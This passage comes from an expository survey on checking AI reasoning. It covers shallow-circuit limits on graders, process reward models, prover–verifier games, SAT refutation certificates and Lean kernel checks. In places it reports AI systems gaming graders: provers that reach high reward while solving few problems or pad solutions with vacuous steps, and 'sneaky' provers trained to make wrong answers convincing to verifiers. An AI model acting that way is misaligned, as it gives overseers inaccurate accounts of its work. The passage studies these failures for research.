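| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 | about 1/60 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/120 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The ceilings for S5 and A5 depend on the conjecture. For A4 × Z5, a TC0 circuit can find the product by counting twice. The first count gives part of the running product at every position, which leaves four candidates for the full product. The circuit uses this part to adjust each element's remaining contribution, and a second count identifies the right candidate. The trained models did the first count with an accuracy of 0.999 to 1.000 and then guessed among the four candidates, which gives an accuracy of 1/4.

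The training signal made a large difference too. On parity, models trained to predict the running parities scored at least 0.997 in 15 of 18 runs without writing a chain. Models trained to predict only the final answer scored 0.66 on 8 bits and 0.50 on longer strings. This suggests that a grader trained only on whole-solution verdicts might fail to learn a check that its layers could perform, although He and colleagues did not train graders.

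Four-layer models that wrote only every second running product, or fewer, did no better than guessing, which goes beyond what the theorems predict. A chain with n/2 entries still grows with the input, so this failure does not support He and colleagues' conclusion that a chain must grow with the input. Each step in that chain multiplies three elements, which a fixed table of 216,000 entries can do, so the models seem to have failed because of their training, not their depth.

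Large pretrained models also fell well short of the ceiling. He and colleagues described the group products in words to the openly available Qwen3 language models. With at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.62 on products of four A5 elements and 0.29 on products of eight. With filler in place of its reasoning, it scored no more than 0.03, even on Z60, where the ceiling is 1 and He and colleagues had expected almost no drop. The ceiling is only an upper limit on accuracy, and a model that has learned to work step by step may be unable to use a shortcut that exists.

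On mathematics problems, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.82. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045. The models could evidently find the sentence that stated the answer without following the order of the argument, so this experiment provides no evidence that the last pass checks the steps.

### Gaps between steps

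He and colleagues apply the locality theorem to process reward models, which are graders trained to score each step of a worked solution. They argue that if getting from one written step to the next requires serial work, a one-pass grader cannot judge the second step, because it would have to do that work itself. They base this argument on the theorems and did not train any process reward models or measure their verdicts.

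Suppose the A5 certificate records a running product only after every m elements. To check an entry, the grader has to confirm a claimed product of m elements. Sixty copies of such a grader, each testing one of the sixty elements of A5, could find that product without the prover's help.

- If m is log₂ n, a lookup table of polynomial size can hold every possible block of elements.
- If m is (log₂ n)², the circuit can use tables for blocks of log₂ n elements and then one more table to combine the results. The same method works for any fixed power of log n.
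- If m is √n, no TC0 circuit can do it at large lengths under the A5 assumption. A circuit whose size is a power of n also has a size that is a power of √n, so it would solve the word problem for sequences of length √n.

The first two cases mean little in practice. For 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10, and a table for ten elements has 60^10 ≈ 6 × 10^17 entries. The stretches of 8, 30 and 110 elements that the small transformers handled are a better guide to the gaps a real model might handle, though those transformers were trained only on this task.

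When a gap is too large, a one-pass grader can accept false claims about as often as true ones. A theorem by Miles and Viola (2013), cited by He and colleagues, shows that if TC0 differs from NC1, then at infinitely many lengths a TC0 circuit accepts sequences with a given product almost exactly as often as it accepts random sequences. Since 59 out of 60 random sequences have a different product, a grader that accepts 90% of the true claims across such a gap would also accept about 90% of the false ones.

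Such gaps are less natural in a complete chain of thought than they may seem, because the model produces each token in a single pass over the preceding text and cannot do long serial work between neighbouring tokens. If it skips 1,000 products and writes the next one, that entry is probably a guess. Hidden work is more likely when a model reasons at length in private and then writes a short solution for the grader. It can also occur in latent reasoning, where a model passes lists of numbers instead of text between steps.

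A strict certificate format requires every line to follow from named earlier lines by one of a fixed set of small inferences. The grader can then reject any line that skips steps, even if the line is true. It also rejects correct solutions that leave out steps, so the prover has to write every step out.

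## Experiments with trained graders of worked solutions

AI graders learn from examples, and they may not learn to compute everything their layers could. Most experiments test them on mathematics problems with solutions in ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that programs cannot reliably check such solutions, so a person or a trained model has to judge them.

### Labels for answers and labels for steps

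Developers train a grader on solutions marked right or wrong. The cheaper method compares each final answer with a known one and gives the whole solution a single label, which produces an outcome reward model. The more expensive method has people mark every step, which produces a process reward model. Both models normally read the full solution and score it in one pass, so comparing them tests the effect of the labels but not whether seeing the working helps the grader.

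The first trained graders, in 2021, scored complete solutions and picked the best of several attempts, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). Uesato and others compared answer labels with step labels in 2022. In 2023 Lightman and others found that step labels gave better results on MATH, a set of competition problems, according to *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024).

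If a seven-step solution goes wrong at step 3, a label on the final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. If two mistakes cancel out, the label is "right", and the grader learns to accept both. Labeling each step avoids these problems but takes more work, because a person has to judge every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an average of 7.1 steps per solution in one standard test set and 13.4 in another. Developers have therefore tried to generate step labels automatically, but in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on machine-guessed labels was very poor at finding errors.

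Step-level grading can also improve the model that writes the solutions. *PRIME* (2026) compares two training rewards. One is given for any correct final answer, and the other also requires a grader, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, to find the steps consistent. The table gives the trained models' average accuracy and their accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition.

| Model in training | Test | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and steps |
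|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Average | 37.12% | 41.70% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 21.04% | 29.64% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Average | 43.15% | 47.07% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | 28.85% | 37.14% |

*PRIME* attributes the gain to lucky guesses, which the answer-only reward encourages. But these figures measure the solver, and a grader that accepts many wrong steps could still be useful for training if it rejects enough others.

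### Finding the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, the most common test of step-level graders, a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. *NCV* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 3,400 solutions, in which several human experts marked the errors. Of these solutions, 400 are to elementary word problems and the rest are to competition and olympiad-level problems.

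The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on fully correct solutions. A grader that locates 60% of the errors and passes 80% of the correct solutions scores 69%. A grader that accepts everything scores 0, as does one that always reports an error at step 1. Accuracy on correct solutions measures completeness. Accuracy on solutions with an error is stricter than soundness, because a grader that rejects a faulty solution for the wrong reason gets no credit.

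*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests process reward models on this task. Its method, RSP, estimates the probability that each step is valid and reports the first step whose probability is below one half. RSP scored 9.2% higher than an ordinary process reward model trained under the same conditions. On the MATH problems, it also scored 4.2% higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used grader. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result, but its developers had trained it on many more step labels, so the amount of detailed labelling still seems to matter more than the method.

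Other graders write a long chain of thought before their verdict, which puts them outside the constant-depth limits. *OPV* (2025) reports that most of these models score above 90% on ProcessBench when they only have to detect whether a solution contains an error. Most of the open models still struggle to locate the error. The detection scores can't be compared with those of one-pass graders that must locate the error, so they don't show how much the reasoning helped.

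Detecting an error may be easier because a grader that reasons can solve the problem itself. If its answer differs from the solution's, it can reject the solution without checking any steps. This is possible on ProcessBench because all its problems have definite answers. *OPV* also points out that the benchmark's solutions came from older models that make fairly elementary mistakes, and introduces a harder test with solutions from reasoning models. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* similarly concludes that finding errors in the process remains difficult even for strong process reward models and graders that write critiques.

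*Aletheia* (2026) varied how much a grader of computer programs could reason before its verdict. Larger graders benefited more from reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, raising the training budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added 4.8 points on a test in which the grader picks the best of several programs. Doubling it again added 1.8 points. Only the larger graders with the larger budgets withstood changes designed to mislead them. The paper compares short with long reasoning and has no one-pass grader as a baseline.

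*NCV* instead makes each check as small as possible. It splits a solution into pieces and asks a model three times for a yes/no judgement on their consistency, with at most four tokens of output. Four tokens are too few to take a grader beyond the limits of constant depth, so in theory this is a shallow checker that runs many small tests. The baseline graders read the whole solution and reason about it, either once or eight times with a majority vote.

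None of these benchmarks can test He and colleagues' argument that a one-pass grader cannot judge a step that hides a lot of serial work. The labels mark where the errors are, but not how much computation separates consecutive written steps.

### Learning a step checker from examples

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) work out how many labelled solutions a learner needs to produce a reliable checker, under several definitions of "reliable". Given a problem and the first few steps of a solution, their checker determines whether the last of these steps follows from what came before. It checks a whole solution one step at a time, in order, and the first step it rejects is the location of the error.

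The learner has a set H of candidate checkers, one of which is always right. In the simplest setting, it sees random solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step if it has one, and outputs any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate errs on at most a share ε of new solutions from the same source if the number of examples is at least

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)).

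The bound holds because a candidate that errs on more than a share ε of solutions agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The probability that at least one such candidate in H agrees with all the labels is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is below δ when m reaches the bound. If 100 adjustable bits define the candidates, H has 2^100 members, and about 7,400 solutions are enough for ε = δ = 1%. Another version covers infinite sets of candidates, and the number of examples it requires grows only logarithmically with the length of the solutions.

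But this guarantee holds only on average over one source of solutions. A prover that is told step 4 failed can change that step and try again, and the new solution no longer comes from the source used in training. Even if the source stays the same, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions will accept at least one of 100 independent faulty solutions with probability 63%. An exact checker, such as the AND of clauses that tests a list of running parities, rejects every faulty solution, however many the prover submits.

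Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. For most problems, the checker must reject every faulty solution, whatever its source. They study two cases.

- Each training problem has only a few correct solutions, and the learner sees all of them. It can then create its own wrong examples, by following a correct solution up to some point and replacing the next step with any step that is not on the list. The number of problems needed is the same as in the simple setting. However, the checker also learns to reject valid steps that the list leaves out.
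- Each training problem has many correct solutions, and the learner sees one at random. It can then accept a step only if every candidate that fits the examples accepts it. The resulting checker never accepts a faulty solution, but in the worst case the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm.

With 100 adjustable bits, the second case needs a number of examples proportional to 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Some sets of candidates have a structure that removes this requirement, but sets of neural networks with millions of parameters are not known to be among them. Perfect soundness is therefore much harder to learn than a low error rate.

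*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, drops the assumption of a fixed source. Solutions arrive one by one in any order, possibly in response to earlier verdicts, and after each verdict the learner finds out where the first wrong step was. The analysis counts soundness mistakes (accepting a wrong step) separately from completeness mistakes (rejecting a correct one).

Suppose solutions use 1,000 rules of inference, exactly one of which is invalid, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject each rule the first time it appears, so it may reject 999 correct steps. A learner that may make one soundness mistake can accept every rule until it has accepted the invalid one, and then makes no more mistakes. The 2026 paper proves what the best trade-off between soundness and completeness mistakes is for any set of candidates,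 and allowing one more soundness mistake can prevent arbitrarily many completeness mistakes.

The paper also shows how a checker can strengthen a weak solver, and why soundness matters more than completeness in this use. Suppose a solver gets each next step right 20% of the time, so it completes a ten-step solution correctly about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect checker tests each step and the solver gets up to 30 tries per step, the success rate rises to nearly 99%. If the checker also accepts 5% of wrong steps, one in six accepted steps is wrong, and only 16% of the finished solutions are correct throughout. If it instead rejects some correct steps, the solver just needs a few more tries.

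### Wrong steps that pass

Several groups have looked for weaknesses in trained process reward models. *EST-PRM* (2026) took 4,687 worked solutions in mathematics and changed them in ways that do not affect whether they are correct. A checker that judges steps by their content should give the same verdict before and after, but none of the five public models it tested did. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to the position of a step, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to an inflated number of steps. A model with higher accuracy on ordinary solutions could be less robust to these changes, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a grader will behave once a prover adapts to it.

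In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that process reward models gave high scores to some corrupted solutions. They also found that models trained to maximise such scores reached rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* reports that a model can gain reward by writing long solutions full of vacuous steps. These steps may all be valid, so even a perfect step checker would accept them. The definition that Balcan and colleagues use has the same limit, because it covers whether each step follows but not whether the solution makes progress toward an answer. The certificate for parity handles this with an extra clause that requires the last running parity to be 1. A grader of prose must also finally check that the last line states the claimed answer and that the steps lead to it.

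According to the survey, outcome reward models are harder to exploit because their training signal comes from known answers. This helps only when someone already knows the answer or the grader can work it out.

### Training the prover to be checkable

If a fixed grader fails once the prover adapts, developers can let the grader adapt too. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and another learns to judge them. Anil and others introduced the idea in 2021 for yes/no questions and tested it in small experiments. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family.

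The verifier reads the problem and the full solution and outputs only a score, with no reasoning. Its training labels depend only on the final answer. The prover is a larger model instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. Training goes through several rounds, each with two phases.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
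2. The prover learns by trial and error to raise its score. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for an idealised prover that can produce any solution, a stable outcome of the game exists exactly when a complete and sound protocol does. This guarantee does not cover real models, so they measured soundness by training new sneaky provers against each verifier, each for 8,000 steps. A verifier pretrained with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all these attacks after the first round. With about a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Much smaller verifiers made the training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

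The experiment also tested human readers, contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times, and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the untrained prover's solutions. With the prover–verifier game, the contractors' speed and accuracy improved over the rounds, and at the end the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as at the start. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

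However, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on answers, according to the summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Training a solver to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using separate models to solve the problem and to make the solution checkable. The solver is trained only to get the right answer, and then stays fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing.

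These experiments used small open models, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. The verifier again gave a score without reasoning. The results on 1,024 grade-school math test problems were as follows.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
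| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the second and third rows should be nearly equal by design. Their similarity does not measure how checkable the translations are. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had improved. The honest translations also became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers. They also note that their ordinary game gave the prover no room to think before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

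In both experiments, the verifier's labels came from final answers. A verifier trained this way can learn any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the quality of individual steps is only one such feature. The sneaky prover makes some of the others less useful, because it learns to imitate whatever features the verifier relies on.

### Certificates that a program can check

Amit and colleagues kept the trained prover but replaced the learned verifier with a program. Their task is to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, here 1 and −1, because

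1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The checker confirms this sum and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Every common divisor of two numbers also divides any sum of their multiples, so the sum is always a multiple of the GCD. If the sum also divides both numbers, it must be the GCD. A prover who claims 51 cannot succeed, because every such sum is a multiple of 53 and 51 is not. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, for any pair of numbers and any prover.

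The prover was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared four ways of training it and tested each on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers and coefficients | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
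| Answers and coefficients, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the third row, the model writes its own certificates and learns only from those that the program accepts. This requires no worked examples, but the improvement took about four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. In the last row, the model writes some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute a GCD, before it writes the coefficients. These steps help the model find the certificate but are not passed to the checker. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more of Euclid's steps than they had seen written out, so they had learned to do more than copy the algorithm.

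The share of correct answers fell by about one percentage point, far less than the legibility tax. The larger loss is in coverage. In the second row, 38.5% of all answers were correct but had no valid certificate, so a user who requires certificates would have to discard them. In return, every accepted answer is correct for its particular pair, whereas the 99.8% in the first row is only an average and does not show a user which answers are wrong.

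The numbers in this experiment are small enough for a program to compute the GCD directly, so the certificate saves little computation. For very long numbers, it could also reduce the circuit depth needed, because TC0 circuits can multiply but no TC0 circuit for the GCD is known. If the prover includes the two quotients, 212/53 = 4 and 159/53 = 3, the check takes four multiplications, one addition and a few comparisons. But the method needs a separate checker for every task, and Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for this one. Few tasks have a certificate as simple as Bézout's, and nobody has a program that could check a certificate for a disputed contract or an essay.

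### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have had one grader judge the same problems both from the answers alone and with complete intermediate values, which would be the most direct test. The experiments above vary the labels, the amount of reasoning or the style of the solution, but in nearly all of them the grader always sees some working.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has one of the closest designs. A verifier model reads another model's reasoning, with or without the original question, and reports the answer that the reasoning leads to. This tests whether the answer can be recovered from the steps, but not whether the steps are correct. It also omits the condition that would matter here, the answer without the steps.

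Ordinary mathematics problems would be a poor choice for the missing test. A large grader can often solve a grade-school problem without writing out any steps, so it may judge the answer alone well and gain little from the working. Prose solutions also leave out values, and nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on such problems without help.

Products in the group A5 avoid these difficulties, since He and colleagues give a limit on how accurately a shallow grader can judge them. If half of the claimed products were wrong, a shallow grader that saw only a long sequence and the claim would be right about half the time, assuming the usual conjecture. If it also saw the list of running products, two layers would in principle be enough to check the claim. It is uncertain whether training would find that check, because the small transformers of He and colleagues failed to learn steps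 that combine three elements. In such a test, each wrong list should contain a single false step at a random position. Otherwise the grader could spot wrong lists by other signs, and a high score would not show that it had checked every step.

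## Certificates from SAT solvers, proof assistants and cryptography

A grader of prose has to interpret each line before judging it. SAT solvers, proof assistants and some cryptographic systems avoid this step by fixing the certificate's format in advance, so an ordinary program can check it. The formats differ in how much of the computation the prover writes down and how much the checker has to redo.

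### Refutations with and without hints

A SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies a CNF formula. If it finds one, the assignment is the certificate. If none exists, the solver can write a refutation, a list of new clauses that ends with the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment satisfies it. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if every clause in the list follows from the formula and the clauses before it.

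The usual test for a new clause is reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes that all the clause's literals are false and looks for an existing clause in which only one literal can still be true. That literal must be true, which may leave another clause with only one possible literal, and so on. If the checker reaches a clause whose literals are all false, the assumption contradicts the existing clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

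*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with four clauses: (1) x ∨ y, (2) x ∨ ¬y, (3) ¬x ∨ y and (4) ¬x ∨ ¬y. The refutation adds two clauses. DRAT, the standard format in SAT competitions, lists only the new clauses. LRAT, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced, adds hints that name the clauses to use, in order.

| DRAT | LRAT | How the check goes |
|---|---|---|
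| x | (5) x, hints 1, 2 | Assume x is false. Clause 1 forces y, and clause 2 is then false. |
| empty clause | (6) empty clause, hints 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 is then false. |

Both checkers do the same reasoning, but the DRAT checker has to find the right clauses itself, which is slow when there are millions to search. It can also take many steps in sequence. A clause such as ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c means "if a and b, then c", so unit propagation includes drawing conclusions from a list of rules. TC0 circuits cannot solve that problem in general unless TC0 equals P, and the same is true of checking a single DRAT line.

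With the hints, an AC0 circuit can do the check. Once the checker has used a hint clause, all the variables in that clause have values. The literal that a hint forces is therefore the only one in its clause whose variable appears neither in the new clause nor in an earlier hint. A circuit can find these literals by comparing names, without going through the hints in order. It then checks that every other literal in a hint clause either is in the new clause or is the opposite of a literal that an earlier hint forced. In the last line of the example, x is new in clause 5 and y is new in clause 3. Clause 4 has no new variable, and both its literals are opposites of forced ones, so the check succeeds.

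DRAT and LRAT also let a proof add clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A solver can use such clauses to define a new variable, for example one that stands for "a and b". Definitions can make refutations much shorter. For the claim that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole among n holes, Cook found refutations of polynomial length that use definitions, while Haken proved in 1985 that refutations by resolution alone must have exponential length. Checking a clause that does not follow from the formula requires more hints, including a list for each clause that contains the negation of a chosen literal in the new clause.

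### A 200-terabyte proof

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Even the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided this way. They encoded the problem as a formula with one variable for each number, whose value gives the number's group, and two clauses for each triple. For 3, 4 and 5, the clauses are (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅).

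The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and its DRAT proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. The shorter certificate leaves more work to the checker, as running parities do when they are recorded at wide intervals.

Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described repeating the proof with hints, in a format similar to LRAT. The solver split the problem into a million cases.

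| Stage | Processor time | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | 508 days | 175 TB, without hints |
| Adding hints | 871 days | 389 TB |
| Checking with a verified program | 2,608 days | |

The hints more than doubled the size of the proof. Checking it took five times as long as finding it, but meant that nobody had to trust the solver. The checker was a small program with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, and it used at most 67 megabytes of memory. It needed another 12 minutes to confirm that the million cases cover every assignment, as the proof requires. The cases are independent, so a million processors could check them in a few minutes. But the proof of each case averages 389 megabytes, far too long for a language model to read in one pass.

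The program that adds the hints doesn't need to be correct, because the verified checker tests its output. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* points out that the program may even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one.

Newer solvers can write the hints themselves. *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves that every set of 30 points in the plane with no three on a line contains an empty convex hexagon, used the solver CaDiCaL this way. CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof to a verified checker as it ran, which added little running time and avoided writing a large file to disk.

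A refutation proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula encodes the original problem correctly. If a programmer had left out the clauses for some triples, a refutation would still be valid for the original problem, but adding a wrong clause could make the formula unsatisfiable even when the problem has a solution. The verification in *Happy Ending* therefore also covered the researchers' optimisations to the formula.

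### What the Lean kernel checks

A proof assistant can handle mathematics that does not fit naturally into clauses. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Lean, the most prominent example, uses a small piece of code called the kernel to check whether a proof is valid. People and AI models may write the proof with any tools, and the check does not depend on how it was written.

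The kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function f that turns any proof a of A into a proof f(a) of B. Before accepting f(a), the kernel must check that the statement proved by a matches the one f requires. If the two statements have identical wording, an AC0 circuit can check this by comparing strings.

However, the kernel treats two statements as the same if they become identical after it unfolds the definitions and carries out the computations in them. Suppose a file defines a function that keeps a running parity p and removes one bit at a time.

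run(p, empty string) = p

run(p, b followed by s) = run(p ⊕ b, s)

The claim run(0, 10110100) = 0 then has a one-word proof, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which states that both sides are the same. The kernel applies the definition nine times, gets 0 and accepts. The proof contains no running parities, so it amounts to a bare answer, and the kernel does the computation itself.

The same one-word proof works for the output of any program that Lean can evaluate, so checking Lean proofs is at least as hard as any problem in P. It can be much harder, because a few lines can define a function that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that no algorithm can always decide whether two Lean expressions are the same in this sense. Real kernels use a method that covers the cases people need but may run out of time on others.

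### Writing the computation out

A prover could record each step of the computation so that a shallow checker can confirm it. The simplest record contains the whole expression after every step. For the parity of n bits, the first expression contains n bits and a running parity, and each later expression has one bit fewer. The total is (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 symbols. For 1,000 bits, that is 501,501 symbols, while a record of only the running parities has 1,000. Most of the longer record repeats symbols from the previous expression, as in the tableau.

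Other computations grow much faster. If a function turns x into the pair (x, x), applying it 30 times produces over a billion copies of x. A kernel avoids this by storing x once and pointing to it. A written record would have to do the same by referring to numbered lines. Each line could then contain one small step and the numbers of the lines it uses.

The kernel's whole run could also be recorded in a routed memory log, which an AC0 circuit can check. A recent proof gives an idea of the sizes and checking times involved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the exported proof takes up more than 61.5 billion bytes. The aggregator HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the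 checker con-leche accepted it in about 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another checker, nanoda, in about 28 minutes.

If con-leche ran on one processor at 1.4 billion steps per second, its run took about 2^38 steps. The routed log would have 76 columns of 2^38 entries and, at 25 bytes per entry, take up about 500 terabytes. That is more than 8,000 times the size of the proof and larger than the Pythagorean-triples proof with its hints. The estimate is rough, and a record designed for Lean could be smaller. But ordinary programs don't need shallow checks, so there is little reason to store such a log.

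### Trusting the kernel

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to check by reading. The day after its release, the Lean community and the people behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, announced that it was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they guarded against errors in the checking.

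They ran several checkers, some written in different programming languages, because independent programs are unlikely to share a bug. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These proofs must assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The groups also ran the checks on an export that contains the proof but no executable code. Lean source files can run programs while Lean compiles them, so a malicious file could interfere with the check.

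A file can also assume what it should prove, for example as an extra axiom. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof without errors.

These checks establish the result about as firmly as anyone can, but they don't explain it. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

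### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

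Errors appeared within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions, and said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

Independent checking has been slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. By late November, experts had found further errors that invalidated the conclusions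 of some manuscripts, and OpenAI had corrected them.

The Lean proofs are more valuable because there were so many attempts. If the model had wrongly accepted its own proof for only 1% of the 4,000 problems, there could be 40 false results among the 372 families, and a correct kernel would reject all of them.

Some results came with no public proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced of it before its release.

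### When the Lean proof differs from the written proof

A Lean proof certifies a theorem but not necessarily the written argument that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a paper and a Lean proof together. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took the model about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

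Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean lemma needs m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the written one. The two proofs also have different bounds on the effect of pressure, and the Lean proof reaches its bound by another method.

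Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

This can happen because the process doesn't test whether the Lean proof follows the written one. An AI model receives a theorem stated in Lean and a written proof, and it revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

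Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the certificate established the theorem even though the user's argument was wrong.

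This matters to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper and to a developer who uses Lean's verdict to train a model to write sound prose proofs, but not to someone who only needs the theorem.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

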